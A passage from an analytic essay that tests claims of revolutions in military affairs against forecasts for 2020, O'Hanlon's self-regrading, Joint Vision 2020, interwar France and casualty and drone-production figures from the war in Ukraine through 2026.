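If the argument holds, the claim of advantage needs revising, because the gain goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely, which may not be the one that invents it or fields the first impressive weapon. Ding extended this claim to whole economies in a 2024 book. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), Ding argues that broad adoption matters more to the rise of great powers than dominance in a few leading industries. For armies, Ding and Dafoe conclude that a large pool of ordinary AI engineers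 would be worth more than a few star researchers.

### Where the lines fall

Both accounts also contain dividing lines. Biddle's depends on a major change in tactics during the First World War. Ding and Dafoe end the electrical transformation around the Second World War and place precision weapons in the next one, which began with the transistor. They admit that one could trace precision weapons back to nineteenth-century electrical inventions.

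Hunters and target shooters used the rifle for more than a century before it replaced the musket as the standard infantry weapon, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes. A historian could date the age of the rifle from its invention, its adoption by armies or the first war it dominated, and these dates are generations apart.

Lines can also mislead about causes. Older histories credited the rise of medieval cavalry to the stirrup, which steadied a rider in a charge. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) quotes a different explanation from the historian Jeremy Black, that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". Foot soldiers can stop a charge if they stay packed together, but that takes long drill and a state that can pay and train them. When the western Roman Empire collapsed, so did the system that produced such troops. Swiss pikemen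 later defeated mounted knights with formations much like those of ancient Macedonia, so infantry recovered without a new technology.

In 2025, Salinas and LeVay argued that drones were bringing a military revolution. Less than a year later, they used Black's argument to reach a more cautious view, that drones in Ukraine owe much of their success to Russia's poor maneuvering. The reversal illustrates how unreliable a dividing line between eras of warfare can be when drawn while events are unfolding. But their new explanation also has a weakness, because almost any weapon does best against an enemy who has not learned to counter it. An analyst could use the same reasoning to dismiss every new weapon until the old ways of fighting had disappeared.

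The strategist Colin Gray was more sympathetic to the idea of revolutionary change. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), he called the concept of a revolution in military affairs (RMA) "irreducibly contestable" and preferred the shortest possible definition, a radical change in the character or conduct of war, because every added detail invites a reasonable objection. Mitchell attributes to him the point that an RMA is an interpretation of events and has no verifiable time and place. Gray still found the concept useful. Stages can be real even when their boundaries are blurred, just as people become adults without doing so on an exact date.

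The objection applies more strongly to the claim that a revolution has already arrived. Gray thought that only war could reveal a revolutionary change, and that even war might not if one side was far stronger. By that standard the 1991 Gulf War is not proof, and Marshall held a similar view. Greenwood reports a similar doubt about drones from the British historian Lawrence Freedman, who thinks their role in Ukraine depends on conditions, such as static front lines, that future wars may not share.

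Gray also doubted that any advantage lasts, because he thought every revolutionary change sets off a search for antidotes, political as well as technical, that eventually succeeds. Greenwood gives a low-technology example from Vietnam, where communist fighters responded to American air power by digging 155 miles of tunnels near Saigon. An antidote can come too late, however, as the fall of France in 1940 showed.

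Gray advised building forces that can adapt to many kinds of war instead of perfecting them for one. The historian Michael Howard had similarly said in 1973 that armed forces always have the wrong doctrine and that what matters is whether they can correct it quickly. Krepinevich's case for early experiments fits this advice.

The table compares these positions on the four claims. Black's objection is mainly about order and Freedman's is mainly about arrival, so the table includes only Gray from that group.

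| Position | Order | Break | Arrival | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krepinevich and Marshall | Accept, though revolutions may overlap | Accept, since old methods suddenly stop working | Accept: a revolution began by the early 1990s | Accept, but early leads are short |
| The Tofflers | Accept, though older forms survive | Accept | Accept: the Gulf War was the first war of the new age | Accept, for the more advanced economy |
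| Fourth-generation warfare | Accept | Accepted in 1989, weakened by 1994 | Accept | Accept: slow adapters risk defeat |
| China's official doctrine | Accept, as layers that develop together | PLA writers disagree | Accept | Accept |
| Biddle | Reject, for land warfare since 1918 | Accept only for the First World War | Reject | Reject for new weapons; skill in the modern system matters more |
| Ding and Dafoe | Accept loosely, as a series of general-purpose technologies | Reject | Accept, but the main effects may take until the 2050s | Reject for first users; broad adoption matters more |
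| Gray | Contestable | Accept, under a minimal definition | Unproven until a war tests it | Accept only as temporary |

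## How the forecasts made in the 1990s turned out

Krepinevich and Marshall thought careful observers could recognize the next form of war before it arrived, while Gray and Howard thought armed forces should expect to be wrong. Forecasts for 2020 that several American writers made in the 1990s can be used to test both views. The writers were fairly good at naming technologies that would exist by then. The one who also rated how fast each technology would improve was no more accurate than a simple rule, and the Pentagon's account of how American forces would win was a poor match for the wars of the next two decades.

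### Eighty-one predictions for 2020

Kott and Perconti, senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, took their forecasts from five sources:

- *The War in 2020* (1991), a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer
- a 1996 article by Newman in the magazine US News & World Report
- a 1996 report by Michael Vickers for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group
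- papers from the Army After Next, a project in which Army officers imagined the army of about 2025
- *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution

They extracted 81 statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and technologies that mattered only at sea or in the air.

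Ten senior civilian scientists in the US Army, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, scored the statements in the fields they knew. Four to ten of them scored each statement, which produced 637 judgments. A statement earned 1 if it was entirely true, meaning that some developed country had at least built the system and proved it in tests by 2020, 0 if it was not true at all, and partial credit in between. For example, most assessors gave 0.5 to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing judgment, with extra weight for the best-informed assessors, instead of averaging the scores.

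The mean score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report two more favorable measures. Sixty-six of the 81 statements (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still active. The last measure is generous because a forecast could meet it even if engineers had still not finished the weapon.

| Category | Example of a forecast | Statements | Mean score |
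|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at visible targets | Electromagnetic gun on an aircraft | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | Drone that marks targets with a laser | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | Defense against missiles aimed at a whole region | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Vehicle powered by a hydrogen fuel cell | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Virus that destroys distant computers | 8 | 0.94 |
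| Sensing | Radar that sees through jungle canopy | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | One live picture from satellites, drones and ground sensors | 16 | 0.81 |

The first four categories concern physical effects, and their 43 statements averaged 0.65. The other three concern information, and their 38 statements averaged 0.87. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a thousand when every statement that was at least half true counts as a success, and 35 times in a thousand when only those more than half true count. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but many of the command-and-control forecasts describe parts of the same networked picture of the battlefield and would tend to succeed or fail together. The evidence for a difference between the groups is therefore somewhat weaker than these probabilities suggest.

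An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They judged about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and no more than 50 percent in any other field. They rated the widespread use of computers in business among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

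Albright suggested that by 1967 computer costs and capabilities were already following steady trends that forecasters could extend. A chip could hold several thousand transistors around 1970, about 10 million in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015. No such trend existed for lasers or electromagnetic guns. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons for the gap were "far from obvious" and left them to later research.

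### How demanding the test was

Kott and Perconti's 0.76 looks far better than most earlier results, but the researchers used different tests.

| Study | What it graded | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 | Experts' average rating was at least "okay" | About 45 percent |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14 percent |
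| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts made from 1991 to 2000 for about 2020 | The technology existed by 2020 | 76 percent (mean score) |

The 14 percent figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, explains in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) that a forecast counts as correct only if the event falls within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. Peters looked 29 years ahead from 1991, so a weapon in the novel would have to appear between about 2011 and 2029. A forecast of a weapon fielded in 2005 would fail under this rule but succeed under Kott and Perconti's.

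Whether a forecast's timing should count depends on who is using it. A research manager deciding whether to fund a technology mostly needs to know whether it will work, while a general planning for a particular decade also needs to know when. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether a technology would work, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins later analyzed 423 long-range forecasts, most of them about subjects such as population and energy, and found that they beat uninformed guesses.

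Kott and Perconti's study does not compare the forecasts with guesses, and some of the forecasts were easy. One was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, but JSTARS had already tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991. Another was that drones would serve as scouts, as Israeli drones had done over Lebanon in 1982. Both would come true if existing uses simply continued. If 20 of the 81 forecasts were as safe as these, the mean score on the other 61 would be about 0.68.

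Other statements contradicted each other. Peters and Newman expected aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform. Peters also expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, which O'Hanlon ruled out. These four statements make up nearly half of the lowest-scoring category, and at most two of them could be true, so the category could not have scored above 0.78 even if all its other forecasts had succeeded. Part of the gap between physical and information technologies therefore comes from disagreement among the forecasters rather than any special difficulty in predicting weapons.

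Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" into "X will be available". This made the statements easier to score, but it removed the difference between forecasts the writer thought 30 percent likely and those the writer was nearly certain of. O'Hanlon had discussed uncertainty at length, and they gave him no credit for it. Confidence matters because forecasters can be badly wrong about their own accuracy. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which was twice the share that did.

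The study has no way to record false negatives, the developments that forecasters failed to foresee. None of its 81 statements concerns a homemade bomb set off with a mobile phone, although roadside bombs became the leading killer of American soldiers in Iraq. The closest is O'Hanlon's good forecast that armies would widely use mine-resistant vehicles, which are a remedy for such bombs.

Kott and Perconti excluded Krepinevich's 1992 paper because it named no date, and Biddle's 1998 article on future warfare because it contained few specific technologies. Their sample therefore lacks both the best-known proponent of a revolution in military affairs and one of its best-known critics. Both wrote mainly about whether new technology would change how armies win, and checking whether a technology exists cannot settle that question.

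One forecast was that a commander would see every enemy vehicle on a screen and could click on one for details. An army could build that display and show that it worked on a test range, but it would still fail in war against an enemy who hid under trees or used decoys.

The result is more useful for the narrower purpose of guiding research spending. Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated it for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* and argued that the alliance can use such forecasts in this way. The evidence supports their argument moderately well for sensors and computing, and less well for guns and vehicles.

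### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of Kott and Perconti's 81 statements, more than any other source. It also forecast how fast whole fields would advance. O'Hanlon wrote it to dispute the claim that a revolution was under way. Proponents of that claim often cited Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and many argued that fields such as rocketry and ground vehicles were starting to advance at a similar pace.

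O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 fields and studied the physics and engineering of each, then asked for comments from experts, including some at weapons laboratories. Physics alone ruled out some hopes. Enthusiasts expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent, but light and radio waves rarely penetrate more than 200 meters of water. O'Hanlon then gave each field one of three ratings:

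- **Moderate:** performance would improve by a few percent, or at most by a few tens of percent.
- **High:** performance would improve by perhaps 50 to 100 percent.
- **Revolutionary:** forces would be able to do important things in battle that had been impossible before.

In 2018, O'Hanlon rated the same fields again, this time in hindsight, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. The rows below show the forecasts from 2000, and the columns show the later ratings.

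| Forecast in 2000 | Number | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 (radar, missiles) | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 (robotics) |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (computer hardware, computer software) |
| **Total** | **29** | **24** | **2** | **3** |

Nineteen of O'Hanlon's 29 ratings, or 66 percent, proved correct. Rating every field "moderate" would have been correct for 24, or 83 percent. O'Hanlon did worse because his middle rating, which forecast fast progress, was wrong all eight times he used it. Seven of those fields advanced only moderately: sensors for chemical agents and for biological ones, communication by radio and by laser, and three kinds of weapon (biological, nonlethal and radio-frequency). The eighth, robotics, advanced faster than he forecast.

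In O'Hanlon's favor, the book caught two of the three fields that changed most, while the simple rule missed all three. Which did better overall depends on how heavily large errors count. If each step between ratings adds one penalty point, O'Hanlon gets 10 points and the rule gets 8. If the distance is squared, so that a two-step error adds four points, O'Hanlon still gets 10 but the rule gets 14.

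But a slightly better rule, "computers will be revolutionary and everything else moderate," beats both. It matches 26 of the 29 ratings and loses only four points on the first scale and six on the second. Anyone who knew Moore's law in 2000 could have applied it. The rule is close to O'Hanlon's main argument, that computers were advancing much faster than nearly everything else. So the regrading supports the general case against a broad technological revolution, but it gives little reason to trust the judgments about individual fields.

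O'Hanlon graded his own forecasts, giving the original work an A-minus. Some of his 2018 ratings look too low by the book's own definitions. He kept infrared detectors at "moderate", although the best arrays had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier. He also kept jet engines at "moderate", although he notes that a modern fighter engine may have twice the thrust of one from the previous generation. If both fields were rated "high" instead, the original forecasts would match 17 ratings and the all-moderate rule would match 22, so the gap would still be five.

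### Why robotics and cyber vulnerability were missed

O'Hanlon names two serious errors, but only one appears in the table. The other was leaving cyberattack and cyber defense out of the 29 fields, even though he thinks the new vulnerability of computerized forces may be the most important development of the whole period.

The robotics forecasts were wrong because the method treated each field separately. An armed drone needs a small processor to fly it, a light camera to find targets, a satellite link to its operator and a precise weapon. Together, improvements in all four made armed drones possible, though no single improvement would have suggested them.

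The attacks of September 11, 2001, gave the American military a strong reason to combine these technologies in drones. Drones could search for small groups of fighters across the Middle East and beyond without risking pilots, and political leaders found them easier to use than other means of attack. By 2018 the Pentagon owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles. To foresee this in 2000, a forecaster would have had to predict the improvements in the component technologies, the idea of combining them, and the wars that made doing so urgent.

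The same progress in computing also made the armed forces more vulnerable to cyberattack. Better and cheaper computers went into weapons, supply systems and the civilian power grids on which bases depend. Officials gave little thought to how an enemy might break into them, and many weapons used ordinary commercial software with known flaws. In 2017 the Defense Science Board concluded that there was almost no major American weapon whose computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon quotes from memory a retired Army general who had worked in logistics, and who said that the Army did not know where its supplies were half the time in 1991 and did much better by 2003, but that a cyberattack could return it to "the dark ages".

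Other writers had predicted part of this. Peters and Vickers both forecast computer viruses that would destroy distant computers, and Lind and colleagues had warned in 1989 that high-technology forces would be vulnerable to viruses. These forecasters were predicting a weapon, while O'Hanlon's error was failing to predict that the American military would neglect its defenses for so long. Nobody yet knows how much that neglect would matter in a war between major powers.

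In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon concludes that scientists' inventions are partly foreseeable over 20 years, because laboratories are already working on them, but that the responses of large organizations are much harder to predict. This agrees closely with Krepinevich, who treated new ways of operating and new organization as separate elements of a revolution. But it makes the theory less useful for forecasting, because the elements that turn a technology into a revolution are the ones O'Hanlon predicted worst.

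The new forecast adds ten fields, including offensive cyber operations and artificial intelligence. It predicts that 2020 to 2040 may be more revolutionary than the two decades before. The added fields fix the omission of cyber but not the problem with robotics, because the method still rates each field separately.

### The Pentagon's picture of victory

Kott and Perconti noticed that their sources also forecast how war would be fought. They thought many of these forecasts prescient but did not score them. Peters's novel shows that a writer who forecasts technology well may not forecast wars well. Kott and Perconti found its technology uncannily accurate in places. In the plot, American troops help a crumbling Soviet Union against Islamic forces armed by Japan. The Soviet Union dissolved in the year the book came out, and no such war has happened.

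The American military set out its own picture of future war in *Joint Vision 2020* (2000), signed by General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Joint Vision 2020 Emphasizes Full-spectrum Dominance* (Garamone 2000), a Defense Department news story, called it the blueprint the department would follow. The goal was "full spectrum dominance", the ability to "defeat any adversary and control any situation", from peacekeeping to major war.

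As in Cebrowski and Garstka's theory, better information would let American commanders act faster than an enemy could react, provided they used it to make better decisions. Their forces could then move quickly into the right positions, strike precisely, deliver supplies exactly when units needed them, and protect themselves well.

Few of the forecasts in Shelton's *Joint Vision 2020* can be scored, because the paper treats 2020 as a "general analytical focus" and not a deadline. The handful of firm dates concern supply, such as a shared web-based data system by 2006. The retired general's account to O'Hanlon suggests that supply tracking had improved by 2003, but it doesn't establish whether the Pentagon met those dates.

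In *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, an article in The American Conservative marking the vision's twentieth anniversary, the historian and retired Army officer Andrew Bacevich called the vision "an elaborate hoax" that the Pentagon had played on itself. In his account, officers believed that information technology would abolish uncertainty, dismissed unconventional enemies as annoyances, and largely ignored history, politics and culture. They then fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that they could not finish.

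Shelton's Joint Vision 2020 is more careful than Bacevich allows. It warns that better information will not eliminate the fog of war and that no one should expect future wars to be easy or bloodless. It calls unconventional methods perhaps the most serious danger the United States faced in the immediate future, and says the psychological effect of an attack might far outweigh the physical damage. It was published 15 months before the attacks of September 11.

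Bacevich also uses one quotation out of context. The phrase "bold leadership supported by as much information as possible" describes how to cope with uncertainty when developing new ideas, but he presents it as the planned answer to unconventional enemies.

The central criticism still stands, because the planners foresaw that enemies would avoid American strengths but proposed the same four abilities for nearly every kind of conflict. In 2003 these abilities worked as intended against Iraq's army, which collapsed within weeks. They were far less useful against insurgents who hid among civilians, where the hard questions were whom to trust and who should govern. In the section on working with allies, the planners asked commanders to understand a region's culture and politics, but none of the four abilities depends on that understanding.

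If "defeat any adversary" was a forecast, it failed. Bacevich concedes that the armed forces had not yet put the vision into practice when the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, so a defender could argue that those wars did not test it. But the United States had spent nearly two decades buying sensors, drones and precision weapons by February 2020, when it agreed to leave Afghanistan with the Taliban undefeated.

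O'Hanlon's expectations about fighting did better because they were more modest. O'Hanlon expected precision strikes to remain an American strength, and fighting infantry and insurgents to remain difficult for every army. Both expectations held through the 2010s, before the war in Ukraine revived the demand for mass. The reason was again physical, as no sensor could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance and nothing had neutralized the rifle and the homemade bomb. But these forecasts were that little would change, and O'Hanlon admits having had little success in predicting which wars the United States would fight, or where.

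### Foresight before the Second World War

Military planners before 1940 faced the same difficulty as the Pentagon. In *We Can See Clearly Now*, Conetta (2006) argues that the future of warfare in that period became obvious only afterwards, although proponents of revolutions in military affairs often claim that it was visible at the time and that only conservative generals refused to see it. Once a war has proved an idea right, historians tend to treat earlier doubts as foolish, even though nobody could have settled them at the time. Conetta wrote the paper for the Project on Defense Alternatives, a critic of Pentagon plans.

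France is the usual example of a country that refused to adapt. Krepinevich faulted it for not adapting enough after Germany's attack on Poland. Conetta points out that France could not have copied the German armored force of May 1940 even six months earlier, because the Germans were still revising it after Poland. Charles de Gaulle, the best-known French advocate of tanks, wanted divisions with almost twice as many tanks as the German ones. Conetta thinks these would have been slow and inflexible, and that France would have discovered this only in battle.

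The French had also tried to learn from the First World War, in which attacks on prepared defenses killed enormous numbers of soldiers. They built fortifications, planned to defend first and hoped to counterattack later. Most of them saw the Maginot Line, which took about 20 percent of their defense spending, as advanced technology. It largely worked, since the Germans went around it. The serious mistake was sending most of the mobile divisions forward into Belgium and the Netherlands, which left no strong reserve to stop the breakthrough.

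The French air force, by contrast, suffered from too many revolutionary ideas. One group of officers followed the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who believed that bombing cities and industry would decide wars. Others wanted aircraft to attack enemy troops and support their own. Control of the air ministry passed back and forth between the two camps, and purges removed more than half of the air force's officers. By 1940 France had 4,360 modern military aircraft worldwide, but many stood in crates or at secondary airfields. In the battle for France, the French, British, Belgians and Dutch together flew 1,610 combat aircraft against Germany's 3,270.

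Neither camp had proof for its theory about the next stage of war. Germany favored air support for its troops, which helped it defeat France but left it poorly prepared to bomb Britain into surrender. Britain and the United States later built the large bomber forces that Douhet's followers wanted, but Germany kept fighting until armies occupied it. A French minister in 1936 could not have known how to divide resources between the two missions.

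Conetta thinks the Germans succeeded mainly because they were willing to take risks. Even during the attack, most of the German general staff did not expect the results they got. The Germans adopted the bold plan partly because Hitler pressed for it and partly because an earlier, more cautious plan had fallen into Belgian hands. The same methods failed in the Soviet Union, where distances were greater and the Red Army learned to absorb armored attacks with deep defenses.

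Signs of this weakness appeared even in France. South of Amiens in June 1940, an infantry division with almost no tanks or aircraft held well-prepared positions against repeated attacks by three German divisions, two of them armored. Its methods resembled those Biddle describes, but by then France had lost too much of its army for them to matter.

Besides the technology, an army has to predict where it will fight, against whom and for what purpose, because these determine which new weapons are important. Germany built no working aircraft carrier, but this hardly mattered in the land war it chose to start. Attackers can predict these things more often than defenders, but they can still misjudge how a war will develop, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not foresee the insurgency.

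Foresight was sometimes possible in the interwar years. Krepinevich observed that by the time war came in 1941, the American and Japanese navies had both recognized much of what carriers could do. Conetta, who argues against confident plans for transformation, writes mostly about armies and air forces in Europe, where the disagreements were deepest. An advocate of transformation could just as easily choose carriers as an example.

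Conetta advises testing rival ideas against each other, building small numbers of different prototypes, and staying ready to change quickly. This is close to Marshall's and Krepinevich's preference for experiments. But experiments have limits. French officers studied how tanks had performed in the Spanish Civil War and concluded that their existing ideas were right. Conetta also doesn't think that uncertainty justifies standing still, because keeping the same forces when the world is changing quickly is also a bet on the future and can be as risky as any other.

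## Whether the wars in Ukraine and Iran mark a new stage

Conetta's warning that the future of war looks obvious only in hindsight applies to two recent wars. Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought the first long war in which two large armies both had drones and precision weapons in great numbers. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used AI on a large scale to help choose targets. There is good evidence from Ukraine that armies now fight differently, but much weaker evidence that either side has gained a lasting advantage. The war on Iran showed that AI can speed up bombing, but it did not show that faster bombing wins wars.

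### Biddle's figures from 2023

After eighteen months of fighting in Ukraine, Biddle argued in Military Times that the war showed continuity with earlier ones, although many commentators thought that drones spotting targets for networked artillery had transformed war. He estimated that Ukrainian gunners had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, and he described the growth in this rate since the world wars as nearly linear, at about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year.

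The trend looks different in absolute and percentage terms. The table dates his estimates for the three wars to 1916, 1943 and 2023.

| War | Casualties per 100 rounds | Yearly gain since the previous war | Yearly growth since the previous war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 2 | – | – |
| Second World War | 3 | 0.04 | 1.5 percent |
| Ukraine | 8 | 0.06 | 1.2 percent |

The absolute yearly gain in casualties per hundred rounds was about two-thirds larger after 1943 than before, while percentage growth slowed slightly. An analyst in 1943 would have forecast about 6 casualties per hundred rounds for 2023 by extending the earlier linear trend, or about 10 by assuming constant percentage growth. The actual estimate falls between the two, so neither measure shows a sudden break, though three data points are too few to show which curve is right.

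The figure for Ukraine is also uncertain because Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used the Ukrainian defense ministry's estimate of the total. If the true total was half as large, the figure would be four casualties per hundred rounds, and growth would have slowed sharply.

He made a similar argument about tanks, that heavy losses do not show they are obsolete. By August 2023 Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they had at the start of the war, and some observers concluded that the tank was obsolete. Few people called it obsolete in 1943 and 1944, when Germany lost 113 and then 122 percent of its starting number and the Soviet Union lost 109 and then 80 percent. Losses could exceed 100 percent because factories kept replacing the tanks.

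Biddle's most striking example is the Battle of Amiens in August 1918, where Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days. That figure counts every tank unfit for action, whatever the cause. Britain began the battle with just over 400 fighting tanks and had six ready on the fifth day, but many of the others had broken down or had crews too exhausted to continue. Amiens is therefore better evidence of how reliable early tanks were than of how dangerous enemy weapons were.

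The figures for 1943 and 1944 are stronger evidence, but they are limited in a different way. An army that keeps its tanks far from the front because drones would destroy them will have a low loss rate, even though its tanks have become much less useful. Biddle's comparison shows that heavy losses alone do not make a weapon obsolete, but it does not show whether tanks in Ukraine could still do their old job.

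### How drones became the main killer

In 2023, just before small attack drones spread across the whole front, Biddle cited estimates that artillery caused as many as 80 to 90 percent of casualties in Ukraine. Pilots of the most common attack drone, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, watch through its camera and fly it, with an explosive attached, into a vehicle or a soldier. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that by April 2026 Ukraine's drone units had about 20 percent of the country's military personnel and caused more than 80 percent of enemy casualties.

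ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports a Ukrainian defense ministry count of 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January 1 and October 25, 2026. The ministry says that it has video of every strike and that Brave1, a government agency for defense technology, verified the strikes. The daily average stayed between about 900 and 1,130 in every month. This high but roughly constant rate suggests that Russian countermeasures were keeping pace with Ukrainian improvements.

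The share of casualties that drones cause is harder to establish. *Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported a Ukrainian estimate of 32,000 Russian casualties a month, which would make June's 27,072 drone casualties about 85 percent of the total. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says* links to a Ukrainian figure of 68,104 Russian losses in November, and drones would account for only about half of those if they kept up their October rate.

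Both totals come from Ukrainian sources, and I would not treat either as settled.

Cameras also record drone strikes far more reliably than shell hits, so a count based on video probably overstates the role of drones. Even the lower estimate is a large change from 2023.

Production grew on a similar scale. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. Davis (2025) points out in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, that one Ukrainian firm made more than 30,000 drones a month while the United States made 50,000 heavy artillery shells. Sensors had also become much cheaper. A satellite-navigation receiver costs about 0.13 percent of what the US Army's portable version cost in 1980.

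Ukraine also reorganized its forces and created a separate service for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the service counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October 2026. That is about 540 a day, roughly half the daily average for all Ukrainian drones that month. Ordinary brigades have their own drone units, which repair and modify their equipment near the front.

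If Ukraine used drones in 2026 at the 2025 rate of 4 million a year, it had used about 3.3 million by October 25. The 302,000 casualties would then come to roughly nine per hundred drones, close to Biddle's eight per hundred artillery rounds. The true figure could be lower if Ukraine used more drones than that, or higher because many drones scout or attack vehicles instead of soldiers. On this evidence, a drone is not much deadlier than a shell. But it weighs a few kilograms instead of about 45, and a country with the world's 57th-largest economy can make millions of them.

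### Revolution or adaptation

Zagorodnyuk argues that these changes amount to a new revolution in military affairs. His test is whether established ways of fighting have stopped working, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Cheap parts let an army buy precise weapons in huge numbers.
2. A Ukrainian computer network called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers, so that an attack can follow a sighting within minutes.
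3. Large formations therefore take heavy losses before they meet the enemy, and Russia now attacks mostly in groups of a few soldiers.
4. Control of the sky by fighter aircraft no longer protects troops, because small drones fly far below them.
5. Both sides change their equipment within weeks, so an army that needs years to buy a new design falls behind.
6. Western doctrine relies on air superiority and large-scale maneuver, so it has become unreliable.

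He also describes "mid-strike" drones, which hit supply depots, headquarters and air defenses 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front. Western armies would normally use aircraft or expensive missiles for this, but Ukraine can do it without controlling the air. This capability is close to the reconnaissance-strike complex that Soviet theorists imagined, but much cheaper. All four of Krepinevich's elements are arguably present, including new organizations.

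Zagorodnyuk qualifies the argument. He thinks fully autonomous weapons remain immature and most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human, and he grants that people rarely recognize such shifts while they are happening. As a former minister who chairs a Ukrainian security institute, he has an interest in persuading allies that Ukraine's methods matter, but his claims about tactics fit the casualty figures.

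Greenwood agrees that drones have transformed the battlefield but calls the change evolutionary. In his view, a revolution must give one side a large advantage over its enemy, and neither army has broken through the other's defenses and kept advancing. He cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Jamming, bad weather, difficult terrain and pilot error contributed. He adds that the drones that got through often failed to destroy armored vehicles and worked best against troops in the open.

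High failure rates matter less than they seem to because each drone is cheap. Davis calculates that one Javelin, an American guided antitank missile, costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 successes. If money were the only constraint, the drones would need a success rate of less than 1 percent to match a Javelin that never missed. But trained pilots are also scarce, and ten attempts take much longer than one.

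Davis also estimates that one pilot can attack an approaching American tank six times before it comes close enough to fire back. If each drone has a chance *p* of reaching the tank, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^6. At the 20 to 40 percent success rates in the British study, that chance is 74 to 95 percent. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, but a jammer that stops the first drone will probably stop the next. A tank can also survive a hit. But Davis cites reports that FPV drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these drones cannot destroy armor.

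Zagorodnyuk and Greenwood disagree less about the facts than about what counts as a revolution. Zagorodnyuk requires old methods to fail, while Greenwood requires someone to win by using new ones. Greenwood's standard is awkward because two armies that adopt the same methods tend to cancel each other's gains. Under it, the machine guns and artillery that ended massed infantry attacks in 1914 would not count as revolutionary until someone found a way to overcome them.

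### What the front line shows

Zagorodnyuk thinks drones currently favor the defender, and the recent movement of the front supports his view. At a press conference on December 6, 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometers that year, compared with about 3,400 in 2025, and that Ukraine had retaken more than 1,200. If the Russian figure does not already subtract the land Ukraine retook, Russia's net gain was about 500 square kilometers, less than a thousandth of Ukraine's territory.

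These are wartime figures from one side. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, also claims that Ukraine retook more land in 2026 than in all previous years of the full-scale war combined. That cannot be right, because Ukraine recovered far more around Kharkiv in September 2022 alone.

The front was not completely frozen, however. *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes Drapatyi as saying that Ukrainian losses fell even though his forces were attacking on two fronts. If this is accurate, a well-prepared army can still attack on a battlefield full of drones, though so far only on a small scale.

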